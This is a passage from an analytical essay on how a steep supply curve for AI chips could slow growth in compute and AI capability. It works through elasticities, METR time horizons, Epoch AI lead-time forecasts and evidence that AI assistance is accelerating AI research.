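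Cunningham and colleagues make a related assumption in their model of AI that speeds up its own development. In one of the model's feedback loops, better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute. They assume that new compute rises one-for-one with output. Under the spending rule, 1 per cent more spending brings only η/(1+η) per cent more compute. The short-run elasticities for AI chips, 0.3 to 0.6, give 0.23 to 0.38 per cent, so this link in the loop would be less than half as strong as they assume. The range for about 2030 gives 0.41 to 0.71 per cent. They left the loop out of their numerical estimates because they expect it to work slowly, and a steep supply curve is one reason to agree.

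### Spending quadruples while supply doubles

Suppose that better chips and new factories double the supply of compute at constant prices from one year to the next, so B doubles, while buyers quadruple their spending. The spending rule gives

Q = 2^(1/(1+η)) · 4^(η/(1+η)) = 2^((1+2η)/(1+η))

Suppose also that algorithms become six times as efficient over the same year. The last column of the table converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 6.5 points per natural-log unit.

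| | Compute | Price of compute | Effective compute | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 12 times | 16.2 |
| η = 1 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 17 times | 18.4 |
| η = 4 | 3.5 times | 1.15 times | 21 times | 19.8 |
| Dividing by today's price | 4.0 times | unchanged | 24 times | 20.7 |

Dividing spending by today's price overstates the compute by 15 per cent if η is 4 and by 100 per cent if it is zero. The effect on capability is smaller because the sixfold gain from algorithms, 0.78 orders of magnitude, is the same in every row. Total growth is 21-fold (1.32 orders of magnitude) with η at 4 and twelvefold (1.08) with η at zero, so steep supply slows growth by about 18 per cent. If every year were like this one, a milestone four years away with η at 4 would be 4.9 years away with η at zero.

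With the short-run range of elasticities for chips, compute would grow 2.3- to 2.6-fold and effective compute 14- to 16-fold. A forecast for one lab needs a different elasticity. A lab with 12 per cent of the world's compute faces an elasticity of around 7, which would give it 3.7 times as much compute, but that figure falls as its share grows.

### If better algorithms need compute

A lab with less compute can run fewer experiments, so its algorithms may also improve less than sixfold.

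One estimate of the loss comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 · (research compute)^0.45

Suppose a lab with 3.5 times the compute gets the sixfold algorithmic gain, or 1.79 natural-log units. A lab with the same staff but only twice the compute has 0.57 times as much for experiments. Since 0.57^0.45 is 0.78, its algorithms improve by 1.40 log units, or about fourfold. Its effective compute grows 8-fold, instead of the 12-fold it would reach if its algorithms still improved sixfold.

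In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. After an adjustment period, that progress is proportional to compute growth, with both measured in logarithms. Under these assumptions, if compute doubles instead of growing 3.5-fold, the sixfold gain falls to 2.7-fold.

| How algorithmic gains depend on compute | Effective compute, η = 0 | Effective compute, η = 1 | Effective compute, η = 4 | Slowdown from steep supply |
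|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 times | 17 times | 21 times | 18 per cent |
| Through Tadepalli's formula | 8 times | 14 times | 21 times | 31 per cent |
| In proportion | 5 times | 13 times | 21 times | 44 per cent |

The milestone that was four years away with η at 4 would take 5.8 years in the middle row and 7.2 in the bottom one. How much algorithms depend on compute therefore matters more to a forecast than whether η is 1 or 4, and economists haven't measured this dependence well for AI research. The middle row seems the most reasonable starting point, because a lab short of chips can still choose its experiments more carefully.

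### Longer lead times

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast a slowdown without using prices. It argued that investors won't fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to invest in steps of perhaps tenfold, waiting for each step to produce a product before funding the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

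| What the lab's money has to pay for | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
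| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The researchers' best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, though they said it could be as little as four months. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push that back to about 2035, for average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The researchers also expected labs to keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

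By late 2026 the slowdown hadn't reached the leading labs, whose compute spending was still growing three- to fourfold a year. Some lead times have also turned out shorter than expected. The 2025 forecast assumed Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030; Epoch AI now expects it to be running at scale by January 2028. But the labs grew partly by renting capacity that other companies had already built, as Anthropic did at Colossus, and growth in global chip sales hasn't sped up, so the forecast could still be right about the world's compute after 2027.

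Forecasts are harder to interpret when they measure clusters in dollars. If the price of compute doubles, a lab reaches a trillion-dollar cluster sooner, but that cluster has half the computing power. A forecast that adds supply delays to a low short-run elasticity would also count the delays twice, because they cause much of the low elasticity.

### Task lengths when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a measure of capability called the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the model takes.

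The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, extrapolates this trend. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes at the end of 2024, and eight doublings would bring the horizon to a month of working time, about 167 hours, in late 2029. According to the paper, such forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and limits on compute would probably slow the trend somewhat.

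OpenAI's compute for research and training had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues argued that this wasn't a coincidence. More compute raises the horizon directly through larger training runs, and indirectly by paying for experiments that improve the algorithms. If both effects follow simple power laws, then

growth of time horizon = c · growth of research and training compute

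where c is a constant and both growth rates are in logarithms. If compute grew 1.7-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to nearly 16. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would then take almost four and a half years instead of two.

The researchers tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, which varied by a factor of about 10,000 across the whole sample. Doubling the compute raised the time horizon by about 37 per cent, and a single slope fitted both families well. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, and when the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the forecast delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

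Their main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which show growth slowing from about 2028. It puts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the trend implies. Adding research staff to the model changes little. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing, growth in time horizons slows by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

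So far, time horizons have grown faster than this theory allows. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, they were growing about tenfold a year. At the old ratio, that would require roughly tenfold growth in research compute, well beyond what the labs' budgets could buy. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR forecaster, describes how predictions made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

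One explanation favours the theory. Labs had been moving compute into reinforcement learning, which started with very little, so its compute could grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the budget. The predicted delays haven't really been tested either, because OpenAI's spending wasn't due to slow until 2028 and the company has since raised its spending plans.

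### What happens if spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* starts from the growth of the largest training systems. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The essay forecast that a site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system. That is 3.55-fold growth a year, of which about 1.4-fold comes from cheaper computing and the rest from bigger budgets.

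If the cost kept rising at its recent pace, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, investors might pay the first sum but probably not the second, unless AI had become a far larger business. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as its price falls. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate of 1.4-fold a year, growing another 2,000-fold would take until about 2050.

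A commenter started from supply instead and got a milder slowdown. In the commenter's estimate, chips get 1.2 times better each year and factories produce 1.3 times as much, so compute grows 1.56-fold. The two estimates differ partly in what they assume about the supply curve. Let a be the yearly improvement in the compute that designers get from each wafer, and b the growth in the wafers that factories would supply at constant prices. If spending is flat, the spending rule gives

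growth in compute = a · b^(1/(1+η))

The table takes a as 1.4 and b as 1.2, Dwarkesh Patel's figures for better chips and new factories.

| Supply elasticity (η) | Yearly growth in compute with flat spending | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 times | 15 |
| 1 | 1.53 times | 18 |
| 4 | 1.45 times | 20 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 times | 23 |

If budgets stay flat, compute grows faster when supply is steep, because prices fall more as new factories open and the same money buys more. Steep supply makes compute respond less to both increases and decreases in spending, so if it slows AI during the boom, it should also soften the effect of a funding slump. This benefit would probably fade after a few years, because chipmakers facing falling prices would stop expanding by a fifth each year. The commenter also thought the estimate might be too high after about 2035.

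The essay predicted that funding would level off, which fits analysts' forecasts of nearly flat capital spending after 2027, although at a higher level than it predicted. The essay was less accurate about training runs. It estimated that the 2026 systems could train models with about 4 × 10^27 operations, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26. The essay also raised the concern that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities that models already had from pretraining, but progress since then makes that less likely.

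In another comment on the essay, a reader expected progress to trail compute by two or three years, because labs need time to learn how to use bigger systems and can run many more useful experiments on the ones they have. Such a lag would affect how to test any of these forecasts, because a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not be obvious in models until 2031 or 2032. The high chip rents of 2026 could still slow capability in 2028, even though models improved quickly while rents were rising.

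### A model with its own supply curve

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes a supply elasticity for compute in an economic model of jobs. Companies in the model give each task to a human worker or to AI, whichever is cheaper, counting both the compute and the human checking that AI needs. The supply curve for compute has the same form as the one in the spending rule, which makes compute expensive to expand quickly. With B fixed, doubling compute multiplies its total cost by 2.4 if the elasticity η is 4, by 4 if η is 1 and by 32 if η is 0.25.

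Esposito and Zhang then assumed that AI became 50 per cent more efficient in its use of compute and that new projects became easier to start. After 15 years, household consumption was 8.03 per cent higher with η at 4, 6.51 per cent higher with η at 1 and 5.70 per cent higher with η at 0.25. The gain was about 29 per cent smaller with η at 0.25 than with η at 4, because the steeper supply curve raised the price of compute and people kept doing more of the tasks.

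Esposito and Zhang's results don't predict how fast models will improve, since the improvement in AI is the same in every case. They do show an effect that capability forecasts leave out, which is that scarce compute can limit how much work people give the best models even if it barely slows those models' improvement. Esposito and Zhang assumed their main value of η, 1, rather than estimating it from chip data, but it falls within the range for chip supply by about 2030.

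### The capability index in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one check on these forecasts. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't reason this way improved by about 6 points a year.

At 6.5 points per natural-log unit, 14 points a year corresponds to 8.6-fold growth in effective compute. If algorithms supplied a sixfold gain, the compute used to train record models needed to grow only about 1.4-fold a year. This fits Anthropic's statement that some of its record-setting models took fewer than 10^26 operations. The worked example's gains of 16 to 20 points are therefore too optimistic in every row, most likely because the compute behind each model grows more slowly than the compute that labs buy.

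Progress then sped up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The gain was 11.5 points in five months, or about 28 points a year. Allowing for the uncertainty in the June score alone, the annual rate could be from 20 to 35 points. Sales of computing power didn't speed up, so a forecast based only on the quantity of compute would have missed the acceleration.

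METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also supports this, but the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

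Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast, to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, achieving that speedup through labour alone requires the square of it, a four- to ninefold increase in research work. Cotra thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because the easiest ideas are found first. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

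Tadepalli objects that Anthropic had strong reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if research compute doubles too. Counting the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out that growth, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments.

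If AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, it could continue for a while even if a chip shortage slows the growth of compute. If extra experiments explain half of it, Anthropic gained part of its speed by outbidding other users for compute, which labs can't all do at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that progress is several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. But METR looked at one company that was buying compute very quickly, so its finding is weak evidence about what would happen in a general shortage.

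Forecasters may soon find it harder to settle such questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### AI that speeds up chipmaking

Most of these forecasts assume that AI doesn't change the supply of chips. It could do so by designing better chips or by helping companies build factories and data centres faster. Cunningham and colleagues plan to add hardware research to their model.

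Better chip designs would help however elastic supply is, because they get more compute from the same wafers for the same money. Suppose AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, so that compute per wafer rose 3.2-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. At 6.5 points per log unit, a lab that used all the extra compute for training would gain almost 4 more ECI points a year, about a quarter of the index's usual growth. This is probably an upper limit for the next few years, since designers also depend on denser memory and new manufacturing processes. AI might also help them redesign chips to use less of whichever input is scarce, as some already do with 8-layer memory stacks.

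Construction is harder to speed up. Epoch AI's researchers suggested in their lead-time forecast that robots could shorten building work and that AI could improve project designs, but they called both possibilities very speculative. Builders can already go much faster with enough money and determination. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years. A chip factory offers less room for such savings because its specialised machines come from suppliers that are already at full capacity.

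A new advanced factory takes four to five years, including about three years of construction. Even if AI did all the planning and paperwork instantly in 2027, the factory would produce its first wafers in about 2030. Forecasts therefore need to include AI-built factories only from 2030 onward.
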